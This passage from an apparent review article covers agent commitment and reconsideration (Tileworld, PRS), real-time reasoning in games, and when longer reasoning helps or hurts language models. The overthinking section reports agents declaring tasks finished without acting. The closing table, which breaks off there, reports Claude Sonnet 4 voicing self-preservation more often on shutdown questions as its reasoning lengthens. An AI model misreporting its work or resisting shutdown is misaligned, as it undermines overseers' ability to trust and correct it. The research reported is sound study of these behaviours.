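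The most committed robot had the higher average score at every rate of change. Its advantage was moderate, and statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because the robots sometimes completed every task. In the fastest, both robots failed at nearly everything.

Between these extremes, the advantage of commitment grew with the rate of change up to a point, then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. A faster-changing world presents more options and leaves less time to consider them, so filtering helps more. But the robot also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good opportunity matters more.

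Pollack therefore found no rate of change at which the least committed robot won, whereas Schut and Wooldridge found a wide range of rates at which it did. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how long planning took. Schut and Wooldridge's cautious robot overtook the bold one when planning was instant, and the argument for commitment depends on reasoning taking time. The two worlds also differed in so many other ways that the results don't give a general threshold for when to be cautious.

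### Reconsidering after particular events

A robot that reconsiders every five steps does so even if nothing has happened. Cariani objects that reconsideration should depend on how the world and the agent have changed, not just on how much time has passed. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to a plan until a specified event occurred, such as the hole they were heading for disappearing or a nearer one appearing. Like a cautious robot, such an agent can abandon a vanished target immediately, but it doesn't have to make a new plan at every step.

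Pollack and Ringuette had already built a simple filter override of this kind. Their robot reconsidered when

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v

where the experimenter chose the threshold v. If v is 15, a robot heading for a 20-point hole ignores a new one worth 30 and considers one worth 40. A very low v lets everything through and makes the robot cautious. The test takes almost no time because the robot can read the points directly, but points aren't always what matters. Suppose a robot needs 10 more points to reach its target total and is crossing the grid towards a 30-point hole. A 10-point hole appears on the next square. The robot should take it, and the rule ignores it.

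Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, tried a different set of triggers on Milou, a simulated robot that collects potato crisps from rooms A and B of a food factory and takes them to a laboratory. One program navigates and constantly reports two numbers between 0 and 1, measuring how nearly Milou has reached its current goal and how adequate its current route is. A separate program chooses the goals, and it deliberates when the measure of progress rises or the measure of adequacy drops.

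About 20 seconds into the run, Milou found the door to room A closed. The navigation program found another route through a cluttered corridor, but its adequacy was only 0.2, so the other program deliberated and sent Milou to room B first. When Milou returned, the door to A was still closed, and the adequacy dropped again. The drop again triggered deliberation, but this time it was useless because there was no alternative, and Milou kept the same goal.

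Milou also could not recognise new opportunities, such as an open door that offered a shortcut, because the navigation program never reported them to the program that chose the goals. Schut and Wooldridge describe a more systematic method by Manuela Veloso and her colleagues, in which the agent monitors the features of the world that its plan depends on and replans if one of them changes. Someone still has to work out which features those are for each domain.

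### How the Procedural Reasoning System interrupts itself

An agent that reconsiders after particular events has to notice them, even if they happen while it is reasoning. The Procedural Reasoning System does this by working in short cycles. It stores beliefs, goals, a library of plans and the set of plans it has adopted. In each cycle, new beliefs and goals make certain plans applicable, and the system adopts one of them, executes one step of an adopted plan, and then checks for new events. It also has some built-in commitment, because by default it keeps using the method it has chosen for a goal until that method fails, even if a better one becomes available.

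*Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) describes a system that deliberates by running "metalevel" plans, which act on its own beliefs, goals and adopted plans. One such plan might choose between several ways of repairing a leak. The system executes metalevel plans one step at a time, like any other plans, so a new event can interrupt deliberation after any step. Metalevel plans can also choose between other metalevel plans. This does not go on forever, because when no further metalevel plan applies, the system picks at random from those it has. A designer can make the agent more cautious by giving its metalevel plans conditions that occur often, or bolder by giving them conditions that occur rarely.

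Ingrand and Georgeff claim a guaranteed limit on the time the system takes to notice an event. Let p be the longest time that any single step can take, n the largest number of events that can occur in a second, and t the longest time the system needs to find the plans that apply to one event. In the worst case, an event occurs just as the longest step begins, and the system also has to process the other events that arrive before it has finished. If the total delay is R, up to nR events arrive during it, so

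R = p + nRt, which gives R = p / (1 − nt)

The formula holds only if t is less than 1/n, meaning the system can process events faster than they arrive. If the longest step takes 1 second and each event takes 0.1 seconds to process, the limit is 2 seconds for five events a second and 10 seconds for nine. With ten events a second, there is no guarantee. The designer can lower the limit by breaking actions into shorter steps.

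This is a limit on reaction time, the time until the system notices an event. Response time, which includes dealing with the event, has no general limit because deciding what to do may take arbitrarily long. Ingrand and Georgeff suggest that the designer either use only decision procedures that are certain to finish within a known time, or add a scheduling plan that interrupts other deliberation and acts on its results so far. Anytime algorithms suit the scheduling plan well.

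They tested the system on faults in the thrusters that control the space shuttle's orientation, a job that occupied at least four mission controllers on a normal flight. In a six-minute simulation with a failed pressure sensor, a faulty regulator and a leak, the system usually detected events within a few sixtieths of a second and always within one second. Mission controllers who evaluated it found that it carried out procedures much faster than they or the astronauts could. Its response times were hard to interpret because many procedures involve waiting, for example for pressure to drop or for an astronaut to flip a switch.

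### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

After an agent notices an event, it must still decide whether the event is a reason to reconsider. Parsons and colleagues define the ideal as deliberating when, and only when, doing so would change the agent's intentions, meaning the goals or actions it has committed to. Milou met this standard the first time it found the door closed, but not the second.

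An agent can't apply the test directly, because it would have to deliberate to find out whether deliberation would change its intentions. Bratman and colleagues made a similar point in a footnote. If an override could trigger deliberation exactly when deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt the new option whenever the override was triggered, without deliberating. Cariani adds that the override has to use much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. A test that uses so little computation can only imperfectly predict the result of deliberation.

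The ideal also ignores the time deliberation takes. When Rosie deliberated and decided to repair the old tube, its new intention was better than the previous one, but not by enough to justify the time. A more accurate standard would require the improvement to be worth more than the time spent deliberating, which is the value of computation applied to a plan already under way.

Schut and Wooldridge took this approach and adapted Russell and Wefald's method to it. Their adaptive robot treats deliberation as one more possible action and compares its estimated value with that of taking the next step in the current plan. In Tileworld the comparison reduces to a short rule. Let d be the distance to the hole the robot is heading for, D the average distance from the robot to all the squares on the grid, and h the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. The robot keeps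 going if

d < D / h

and otherwise deliberates. The more new holes there are, the more likely it is that one of them is close. If D is 10 and the robot's target is 4 squares away, two new holes give 10/2 = 5 and the robot keeps going, while three give about 3.3 and it deliberates. The robot doesn't need to know where the new holes are. It does need to know how fast they tend to appear, and Schut and Wooldridge supplied this in advance.

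When planning took no time, the adaptive robot beat both the bold and the cautious robot at every rate of change. Its lead over the bold robot shrank as planning took longer. When planning took four time steps, the two were about equally effective, although the adaptive robot made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count this as a win for the adaptive robot, which is fair if moving uses fuel or wears out parts, but their Tileworld score doesn't penalize moves.

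The adaptive robot also reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a longer planning period, so replanning sooner makes sense. This conflicts with the argument for commitment, in which slow deliberation is a reason to deliberate less. The behavior may be a side effect of the robot's rule, which omits the planning-time term that their general model subtracts.

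Cariani criticises the rule for ignoring how many points the new holes are worth and how close they actually are. Cariani also objects more broadly that the robot is only running a simple check on its surroundings, and that calling this an estimate of the value of deliberation explains very little. Cariani would rather use such checks openly. An agent would reconsider when an option that conflicts with its plan looks good enough in some respect that it can assess with almost no computation, such as the points for a hole. The override would still take little computation and would work beyond Tileworld, but the agent would miss options whose advantages only become clear after some thought.

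## Agents playing games that do not wait

In Tileworld, the experimenter decided how many steps each plan would take. In three later studies, a small video game keeps running while the agent computes, so the delay depends on how much computation it does. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues trained a network to choose how long a search program plans. Wen, Ye and colleagues ran a fast and a slow language model side by side. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues trained a language model to reason under time pressure. All three had to deal with agents reasoning from outdated observations and finding good moves for positions that no longer existed.

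### The game loop

In most experiments with game-playing agents, the game sends the agent an observation and waits for a reply. A real-time game runs on its own clock:

1. The game sends the agent its current state.
2. The agent thinks until the next tick of the clock.
3. If the agent has chosen an action by then, the game applies it. If not, the game applies a default, such as doing nothing or continuing in the same direction.
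4. The game advances one step, and the loop repeats.

If an agent needs five ticks to choose a move, the game makes four default moves first. In Snake, the default is to keep going straight, so if the snake is two squares from a wall, it hits the wall before the agent has chosen. The Othello programs subtracted a penalty for the time each computation took, but a game that does not wait needs no such penalty because thinking too long already lowers the score, by an amount that depends on the state of the game.

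### A gate that chooses the planning time

*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) presents an agent built from a slow planner, a fast "reflex" policy that acts while the planner runs, and a gate that sets how long the planner can run.

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network. The network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates how well the game will go. These are quick guesses, and the search checks them. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path through possible futures until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network rates that position, and the search passes the rating back to every move along the path. At each position s on the way down, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

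Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average rating of move a so far, π is the probability the network gave it, N(s) counts visits to position s, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried a from s, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the search keeps returning to moves that have done well but also tests promising moves it has tried less often. When the simulations run out, the agent plays the move the search tried most often.

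Running more simulations produces better moves but takes longer. In a 9×9 Go tournament between players allowed different numbers of simulations, the average score rose from 0.31 with 16 simulations per move to 0.78 with 96.

The reflex policy is the same network without the search, and it selects a move in about two milliseconds. The planner runs 32 simulations per frame, and the gate gives it between one and four frames. If it gets four, the reflex policy plays the first three frames while the planner runs 128 simulations, and the planner's move takes effect on the fourth. At nine frames a second, four frames last a little under half a second. The planner runs 32 simulations per frame however many frames it gets, so a longer plan puts more simulations into a single move without using more computation per frame.

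To avoid planning from an outdated observation, the planner first simulates the moves that the reflex policy is about to make. It then searches for its own move from the position in which that move will be played.

The gate is a small network whose inputs are the game state, the planner's internal features and the planner's estimate of how well the game is going. Muppidi and colleagues trained it by trial and error, using the game's own score, and left the planner unchanged. Running the gate takes a tiny fraction of the time a search takes, so the regress objection is not a problem in practice.

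They also tested the method on two board games, Speed Hex and Speed Go. As in speed chess, the board doesn't change while a player thinks, but each simulation takes one unit off the player's clock. A player who runs out of time can make only reflex moves from then on. In another version of Speed Hex, running out of time lost the game immediately. This version was easier for the gate, which could win largely by conserving time.

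| Game | Score with the gate | Best fixed budget | Score with that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2370 | 3 frames | 2149 |
| Tetris | 45.6 | 3 frames | 27.6 |
| Snake | 16.54 | 1 frame | 14.91 |
| Speed Hex | 0.58 | 128 simulations | 0.43 |
| Speed Go | 0.59 | 64 simulations | 0.51 |

The gate beat the best fixed budget in all five games, by about 10% in Pac-Man and Snake and by 65% in Tetris. It also beat hand-designed rules for the board games. In Hex, the better rule always ran as many simulations as possible and scored 0.46. In Go, the better rule saved time for the middle of the game and scored 0.50.

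In Pac-Man, the gate chose shorter plans when the agent was in more danger: one frame when a ghost was close, two when the nearest ghost was at a moderate distance, and four when it was far away. Muppidi and colleagues write in a caption that the policy "plans deeply precisely when the state is dangerous or constrained", which fits their Tetris and Snake results but not their Pac-Man result. In Tetris, the gate chose one frame almost exclusively on nearly empty boards, and two or four frames when blocks filled roughly a quarter to a third of the board. In Snake, it usually chose one frame but planned longer when the snake had little room. Three-frame plans made up 3.2% of its choices overall and 13.5% just after the snake had eaten and grown.

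The value of computation can explain both patterns. Danger makes a better move more valuable, but it may also make delay more harmful. On a crowded Tetris board, a badly placed piece does lasting damage, but the piece still has several rows to fall, so the agent has time to plan for a few frames. A ghost that is almost touching Pac-Man may catch him in that time. A rule that always allowed more thought when the stakes were high would do well in Tetris but badly in Pac-Man.

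In Pac-Man, the gate may have learned to decide when to plan partly from the time elapsed, not just from the state of the game. When Muppidi and colleagues blanked out the gate's direct view of the game, its score did not fall (2379, against 2246 in the same test with all inputs). Blanking out the time elapsed lowered the score to 1571. The gate could still get information about the ghosts from the planner's features, and blanking those out lowered the score to 1813. But the gate planned less towards the end of each game, so at least part of its choice depended on how long the game had been running.

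The gate also worked outside the training simulation. Muppidi and colleagues ran the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another, so the game continued while the planner searched. At nine frames a second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. But on the slowest of three types of processor, the Tetris planner missed almost none of its deadlines at eight frames a second and about half of them at twelve.

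A more serious limitation is that the planner needs a perfect simulator of the game. Without one, it couldn't work out exactly where the reflex moves would lead, and its chosen move might again suit the wrong position. Muppidi and colleagues suggest using a learned model of the environment, but they haven't tested this. The gate also sets a budget rather than applying a stopping rule. If it allots four frames, it doesn't reconsider until they are over, and only the reflex policy can respond to a surprise.

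### A fast and a slow language model

A language model has no exact simulator to consult, and its chain of thought can take minutes. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which tests how such models perform in three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it eats apples that vanish after a while. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a scripted partner.

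The gym measures time in tokens. The game advances one step in the time the agent takes to generate a set number of tokens, from 32,000 in the slowest setting to 4,000 in the fastest. The results therefore don't depend on hardware, and Wen and colleagues checked that tokens are a good stand-in for time. On DeepSeek's own service, each token took about 0.047 seconds, so a step of 8,000 tokens lasted about six minutes, which is extremely slow by human standards.

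Wen and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a long chain of thought, and chose one action per step. The planning agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which could reason across as many steps as it needed and then produced a series of actions. Each score was an average of 32 runs per game, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On games of medium difficulty, the planning agent scored 0.92 at 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 at 4,000. The reactive agent always acted in time, but at 8,000 tokens per step its score dropped from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

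One game of Snake illustrates both weaknesses. The reactive agent headed for the nearest apple, entered a trap and died three steps later. The planning agent had worked out that the apple was a trap and that it could safely wait. But it was still reasoning about the board from two steps earlier, and in the meantime the default action moved its snake left. When it carried out its plan, the snake was no longer where the plan assumed, and it crashed into a wall. A language model's plan can be out of date before its first step, whereas the plans of the bold robots in Tileworld went out of date during execution.

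Wen and colleagues tried stopping the reasoning model at the deadline, using budget forcing with a cap of 4,000 tokens. The average score was 0.01, against 0.39 for the reactive agent under the same conditions. R1 produced useful actions mainly when its reasoning finished within the cap. When it didn't, the agent usually did nothing, so R1's chain of thought was not an anytime algorithm. A looser cap of 8,000 tokens worked better in Overcooked, where R1 scored 0.66 at medium difficulty and V3 scored 0.37, but R1 still scored zero in Freeway. Telling a model its budget in advance wasn't reliable either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a built-in budget setting, often exceeded the budget it was given.

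Wen and colleagues' solution, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel. R1 reasons without interruption about the position it started from. Towards the end of each game step, V3 receives the latest observation and whatever R1 has written so far, and chooses an action before the tick. V3 is prompted to treat R1's reasoning as a "strategic reference" that may be out of date. In the game of Snake above, R1's unfinished reasoning contained the warning about the apple, and V3 had the snake's current position. AgileThinker moved up, towards a safer apple. R1's reasoning was therefore useful to V3 even though it did not yet contain an action.

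AgileThinker's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time allowed per step shrank from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder. In Snake, the planning agent alone beat AgileThinker at 32,000 tokens per step (0.96 to 0.83), and the reactive agent alone beat it at 4,000 (0.48 to 0.42). Running both models helps most when there is too little time for a full plan but enough for some useful reasoning.

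The designer also has to decide how many of each step's tokens V3 gets. With only 500, V3 had too little time to use R1's output. If the allowance was too large, V3 started before R1 had written much, then sat idle after choosing its action. The best allowance was about 5,000 of the 8,000 tokens in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games, though AgileThinker beat both single agents over a wide range of allowances.

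AgileThinker needs access to the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide. Wen and colleagues therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test a reduced version in which the fast agent saw only finished plans. In Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, this version scored 0.26, compared with 0.05 for planning alone and 0.12 for reacting alone.

In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) divided the work similarly among several running copies of one model. The copies read each other's internal memory directly, which is faster than passing text. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, one copy of a Qwen model reasoned in the background about what to do, for example turning right until it was aiming at a particular enemy. A faster routine turned that reasoning into an action for each frame. The agent reacted much faster than the same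 model did when it had to finish reasoning before every action, and it kept the benefit of the reasoning. Yakushev and colleagues did no extra training and present the result as a demonstration of a basic ability rather than strong play.

### Training a model against the clock

The models in AgileThinker had learned to reason on problems that stayed the same while they reasoned. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) changed the training instead. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model with four billion parameters, on versions of Snake and Frogger, another game about crossing traffic. Each game had three training tasks and a fourth used only for testing, which in Frogger was to cross the road and come back. The games advanced every 50 to 400 tokens, so even the slowest setting was ten times faster, in tokens, than the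 fastest one in Wen and colleagues' gym.

The method, real-time reasoning training, makes three changes to ordinary training. The most basic change is that the game keeps moving while the model practises. When the model hasn't produced an action by the next tick, the game continues without one, and the model gets less reward if this turns out badly.

Schneider and colleagues also changed when the model sees the game. In an ordinary agent loop, a new observation arrives only after an action, so a model that reasons for three ticks sees none of the changes during that time. They instead inserted each new state into the model's chain of thought as soon as the game produced it. The model can then drop a line of reasoning and move at once when a car appears.

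Finally, they sped up the clock gradually. Training began with 1,600 tokens per tick, and every 40 training steps they multiplied this number by a constant ρ. If the target is T tokens per tick after 640 steps, then

ρ = (T / 1600)^(40/640)

For a target of 50 tokens per tick, ρ is about 0.805, so each change cuts the time allowed per tick by about a fifth. Halfway through training, the model still has about 283 tokens per tick, so it can learn to play well first and to play quickly later.

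Schneider and colleagues added the changes one at a time to measure what each contributed. The table shows the share of the available reward that the model earned in Snake.

| Training | 200 tokens per tick | 100 | 50 | 50, unseen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + practice in real time | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
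| + gradually faster clock | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Practice in real time made the largest difference overall. New observations helped a lot at 200 tokens per tick but little at faster speeds, where the gradual speed-up mattered more. The order in which these were added may affect the numbers. A model that trains at 50 tokens per tick from the start may never learn to reason well, which would leave little reasoning for new observations to correct. The experiment doesn't show how much the observations would add if the gradual speed-up were already in place.

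The model that had trained only in games that wait for the player lost at least 97% of its reward on every task at the fastest clock. It had learned the games well. On the unseen Frogger task, all of its failures came from the game changing while it was still reasoning, rather than from choosing a bad move. It won 49% of games at 400 tokens per tick and none at 50.

Schneider and colleagues also trained a model with budget forcing, which made it act before every tick. This model was never late, but at 50 tokens per tick it made a fatal mistake in 76% of games and won the other 24%. The model with all three changes won 69% of games, was too late in 19% and made a fatal mistake in 12%. Unlike the budget-forced model, it could sometimes let a tick pass to finish reasoning.

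The model trained with budget forcing was nevertheless the strongest competitor, and at 400 tokens per tick it won slightly more often than the model with all three changes (97% to 95%). Cutting off the reasoning had failed badly in Wen and colleagues' test, but their model had never been trained under a cap. Although the models and games also differed, a model can probably learn to have a usable action ready in time.

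AgileThinker did poorly in the same tests, earning only 18% of the reward on unseen tasks. This is little evidence of how it would perform with larger models, because Schneider and colleagues built it from their small model, which they had trained in games that wait for the agent to move. They also gave it far fewer tokens per tick than Wen and colleagues had. Its slow thread could write only 50 tokens between moves, too few to give much useful advice.

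Reasoning still helped at these speeds. A version of the model trained to act without reasoning was never late, but both models that reasoned under time pressure matched or beat it at every speed.

### What the agents learn and what the designer sets

| | Learned gate | AgileThinker | Real-time reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Muppidi and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Schneider and colleagues |
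| What training teaches | How long to plan each move | Nothing new | When to reason and when to act |
| What the designer sets | The possible budgets and the planner | The fast model's share of each step | The training clock and its schedule |
| What happens during long reasoning | The reflex policy acts | The fast model acts | The default action applies |
| How the agent copes with change | It simulates the delay in advance | The fast model sees the latest state | New states enter the chain of thought |

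Only the third agent can decide partway through a chain of thought that it has reasoned enough. Its learned stopping rule takes new observations into account, whereas the gate fixes the number of frames before the planner starts. AgileThinker never has to make this decision because it always reasons and always acts, but this requires running two models at once.

The third agent is also the only one with nothing to act for it while it reasons. The other two can deliberate for a long time because sensible moves are still made in the meantime. A slow agent with a good reflex policy loses much less by thinking than one whose snake keeps going straight.

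### Larger models and less familiar tasks

Snake and Frogger have simple rules, few possible actions and a complete description of the board in text. Tests with much larger models suggest that the problem also occurs in harder settings. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 small games that an agent plays through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In one, the agent has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra at very high reasoning effort could evidently solve most of the games, but it was usually too slow to pass them at normal speed. It passed 9% at normal speed, 57% when the games ran 64 times slower and 75% when they paused for each decision.

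At normal speed, Astra passed 8% of the games at low effort, and raising the effort made almost no difference. When the games paused, raising the effort from low to very high increased its pass rate from 58% to 75%. A person who had not seen the games before passed 9 out of 20 at normal speed, so the games are hard for people too, but not impossible.

Choosing a smaller model is another way to save time. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes the trade-off in simulated trading and the fighting game Street Fighter, where larger models tend to give better answers but more slowly. A fast policy does not have to be a language model. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) compared a tiny specialised network with slower models in Doom, at a reduced pace that gave the slower models more time. The network survived for an average of 33 steps, while two reasoning models, which took 12 and 27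 seconds per decision, survived for 15 and 14. One of the reasoning models played only three games and the other only five.

A capable model can also write its own reflex policy, which works well when the model can tell in advance what a good reaction will be. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code, its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found the keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Wen and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with R1, and the results depended heavily on the game. At 16,000 tokens per step, R1's programs scored 0.96 in Freeway, where a simple search finds the best route, but only 0.23 in Snake, where they searched just a few moves ahead.

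*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as bidding in a live auction. The best success rate in real time was 44%. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the environment paused and 14% when it didn't. To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of server speed, Tang and colleagues also used a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens. On that clock, raising the effort from low to high cut Claude's success rate from 44% to 30% but increased Kimi-K3's from 24% to 36%. More reasoning can therefore help even under time pressure, depending on the model.

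An AI judge examined the failed real-time attempts and attributed 19% of them to reasoning that didn't fit the time available. In the board game Gomoku, for instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, then spent twelve and a half seconds rechecking coordinates. The gate and real-time training are both meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

Another 9% of failures came from not keeping track of changes, and receiving a newer observation doesn't always prevent this. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly closed bookings for cancelled cruises, as its task required, but an update then reopened bookings for one of them. The model received a screen showing that cruise as available again, but moved on without closing its bookings again. Putting new observations into the chain of thought helped Schneider and colleagues' model after it had practised using them, but a model without that practice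 may ignore them.

There is much less evidence for the remedies than for the problem. Real-time reasoning training has worked on one small model in two games, and its gradual speed-up requires control over the clock, which a robot on a real street doesn't have. The gate depends on an exact simulator, which few tasks outside games have. AgileThinker needs neither, but its main results come from games that allowed several minutes per move.

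## Tests where longer reasoning helped and where it hurt

Current language models usually score higher when they reason more, but researchers have found cases where longer reasoning made answers worse. Most tests of language models, unlike real-time games, don't penalize slow answers, so lateness can't explain the worse answers on those tests.

### What higher effort settings gain

The best evidence that longer reasoning helps comes from running one model at several effort settings. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores them on an index that combines many benchmarks. The table gives its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, along with scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing.

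| Effort | Index score | Minutes per index task | ARC-AGI-3 score | Cost of ARC-AGI-3 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 62.7% | $26,098 |

Going from low to medium effort adds 9 points on the index and 3.5 minutes per task, while going from extra high to max adds only 2 points and almost 10 minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 also levels off, scoring 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at extra high and 49 at max. The one-point drop is too small to show that the extra reasoning hurt, but it evidently didn't help. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), going from high to max raised that model's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 88.3% to 90.4% but didn't change its score on the easier ARC-AGI-1. According to Anthropic, a new model at low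 or medium effort often beats an older one at high effort.

On ARC-AGI-3, higher effort could even save money. At max, Astra scored more than three times as high as at low effort, and the run cost about a third less. An agent that thinks harder about each move probably needs fewer moves, and it pays for every request it sends. (The scores don't rise at every step, though. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2%, twice as much as at low effort.)

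In these runs, the harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Astra then scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including no reasoning. In the first harness, Astra may have used much of the extra effort to work out the same rules again. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar change for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which then reasoned less per action and scored roughly three times as high as before.

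Besides raising a model's effort setting, evaluators can give it more computation by raising its token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared the usual budget for each benchmark with a larger one, counting all the tokens an agent used on a task, including tool results and repeated attempts.

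| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
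| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains of about 12 points are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. Large starting budgets don't explain the HealthBench result, where a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing.

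These figures can't show where longer reasoning hurt, because McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with the best answer it submitted at any point. When they counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scores didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct fix kept it.

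### Overthinking in software repair

An agent that repairs software can get information by running code as well as by reasoning about it. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how 19 language models balanced the two on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in software projects. They analyzed 4,018 recorded runs, although their results section counts 3,908. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, regardless of how long the reasoning was.

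The agents showed three patterns. In "analysis paralysis", an agent plans without acting. One model, asked to add an option for skipping checks, wrote 20 planning steps and then declared the task finished. In "rogue actions", an agent issues several commands at once without waiting for results, such as editing a file and testing the edit in the same message. In "premature disengagement", an agent quits because it believes, based on its own reasoning, that it has succeeded or can't succeed. One model gave up immediately after getting an error message about a missing file.

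Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each record from 0 to 10 without being told whether the repair had worked. A low score meant that the agent consistently waited for results, and a high score meant that it ignored them. Long reasoning didn't count against an agent if it led to action. An agent that kept trying the same failing fix would still score 0 if it waited for the result each time.

To check the judge, four experts scored 20 randomly selected runs by hand. Cuadron and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between the experts and the judge. This check is weak because the correlation compares the average scores of only four models. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models, and two random rankings would agree at least this well one time in six.

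Models with higher overthinking scores resolved fewer problems. Each extra point on the average score was associated with a success rate 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 points lower among other models. But these are comparisons between models, and a weaker model may both overthink more and fail more. Small models did tend to have the highest scores. Cuadron and colleagues suspect that small models understand the environment poorly and fall back on their own reasoning. If so, a lack of ability causes both the overthinking and the failure. Part of the link also comes from how the score is defined, since an agent that quits before applying a fix gets a 10 and has little chance of success.

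Hard tasks, like weak models, could make agents both overthink and fail. The best evidence against this explanation comes from comparing one model's attempts at the same problem. OpenAI's o1 at low effort resolved 21.0% of problems. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each problem and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, the rate rose to 27.3%. Always picking a successful attempt when there was one would have given 32.0%. With three attempts, the method reached 30.3%, slightly more than the 29.1% that o1 achieved in a single attempt at high effort. A fourth attempt didn't raise the rate.

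The method also saved money. The low-effort runs cost $400 for the whole set of problems, so two attempts at each came to $800, against $1,400 for one attempt at high effort. (The $800 doesn't include the judge.)

Both attempts were at the same problem, so its difficulty can't explain why the one with the lower overthinking score succeeded more often. But overthinking may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. For example, misreading a file early on can make an attempt fail and also lead the agent to give up. Either way, a low score is useful for choosing between finished attempts, but stopping an agent from overthinking would raise its success rate only if overthinking was the cause.

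At high reasoning effort, o1 resolved more problems than at low effort and had a lower average overthinking score (2.43 against 2.77), so longer reasoning wasn't itself the problem. The interface made a much larger difference. When o1 at high effort could request tools through its built-in function-calling format, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score dropped to 1.05. Some of what the judge counted as overthinking may have been trouble with the original format for requesting tools. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole improvement, since it raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on another benchmark.

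### Tasks where accuracy falls as reasoning lengthens

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked Claude and open-weight models to think within a stated number of tokens, adding phrases such as "think harder", and they set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. Larger budgets led to longer reasoning, though its length matched the budget only loosely. In the natural version, they mentioned no budget, collected five answers to each question, ranked them by reasoning length and compared accuracy across the ranks.

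They describe five kinds of failure:

| What happens as reasoning lengthens | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details distract the model | Counting | Claude models |
| The model applies a memorized method to a problem that looks familiar | Counting, disguised as famous paradoxes | OpenAI's o-series |
| Plausible but misleading factors replace sensible assumptions | Predicting grades | Several, including Claude Opus 4 |
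| The model loses focus among many clues | Logic puzzles | All |
| Expressions of self-preservation become more common | Questions about being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 |

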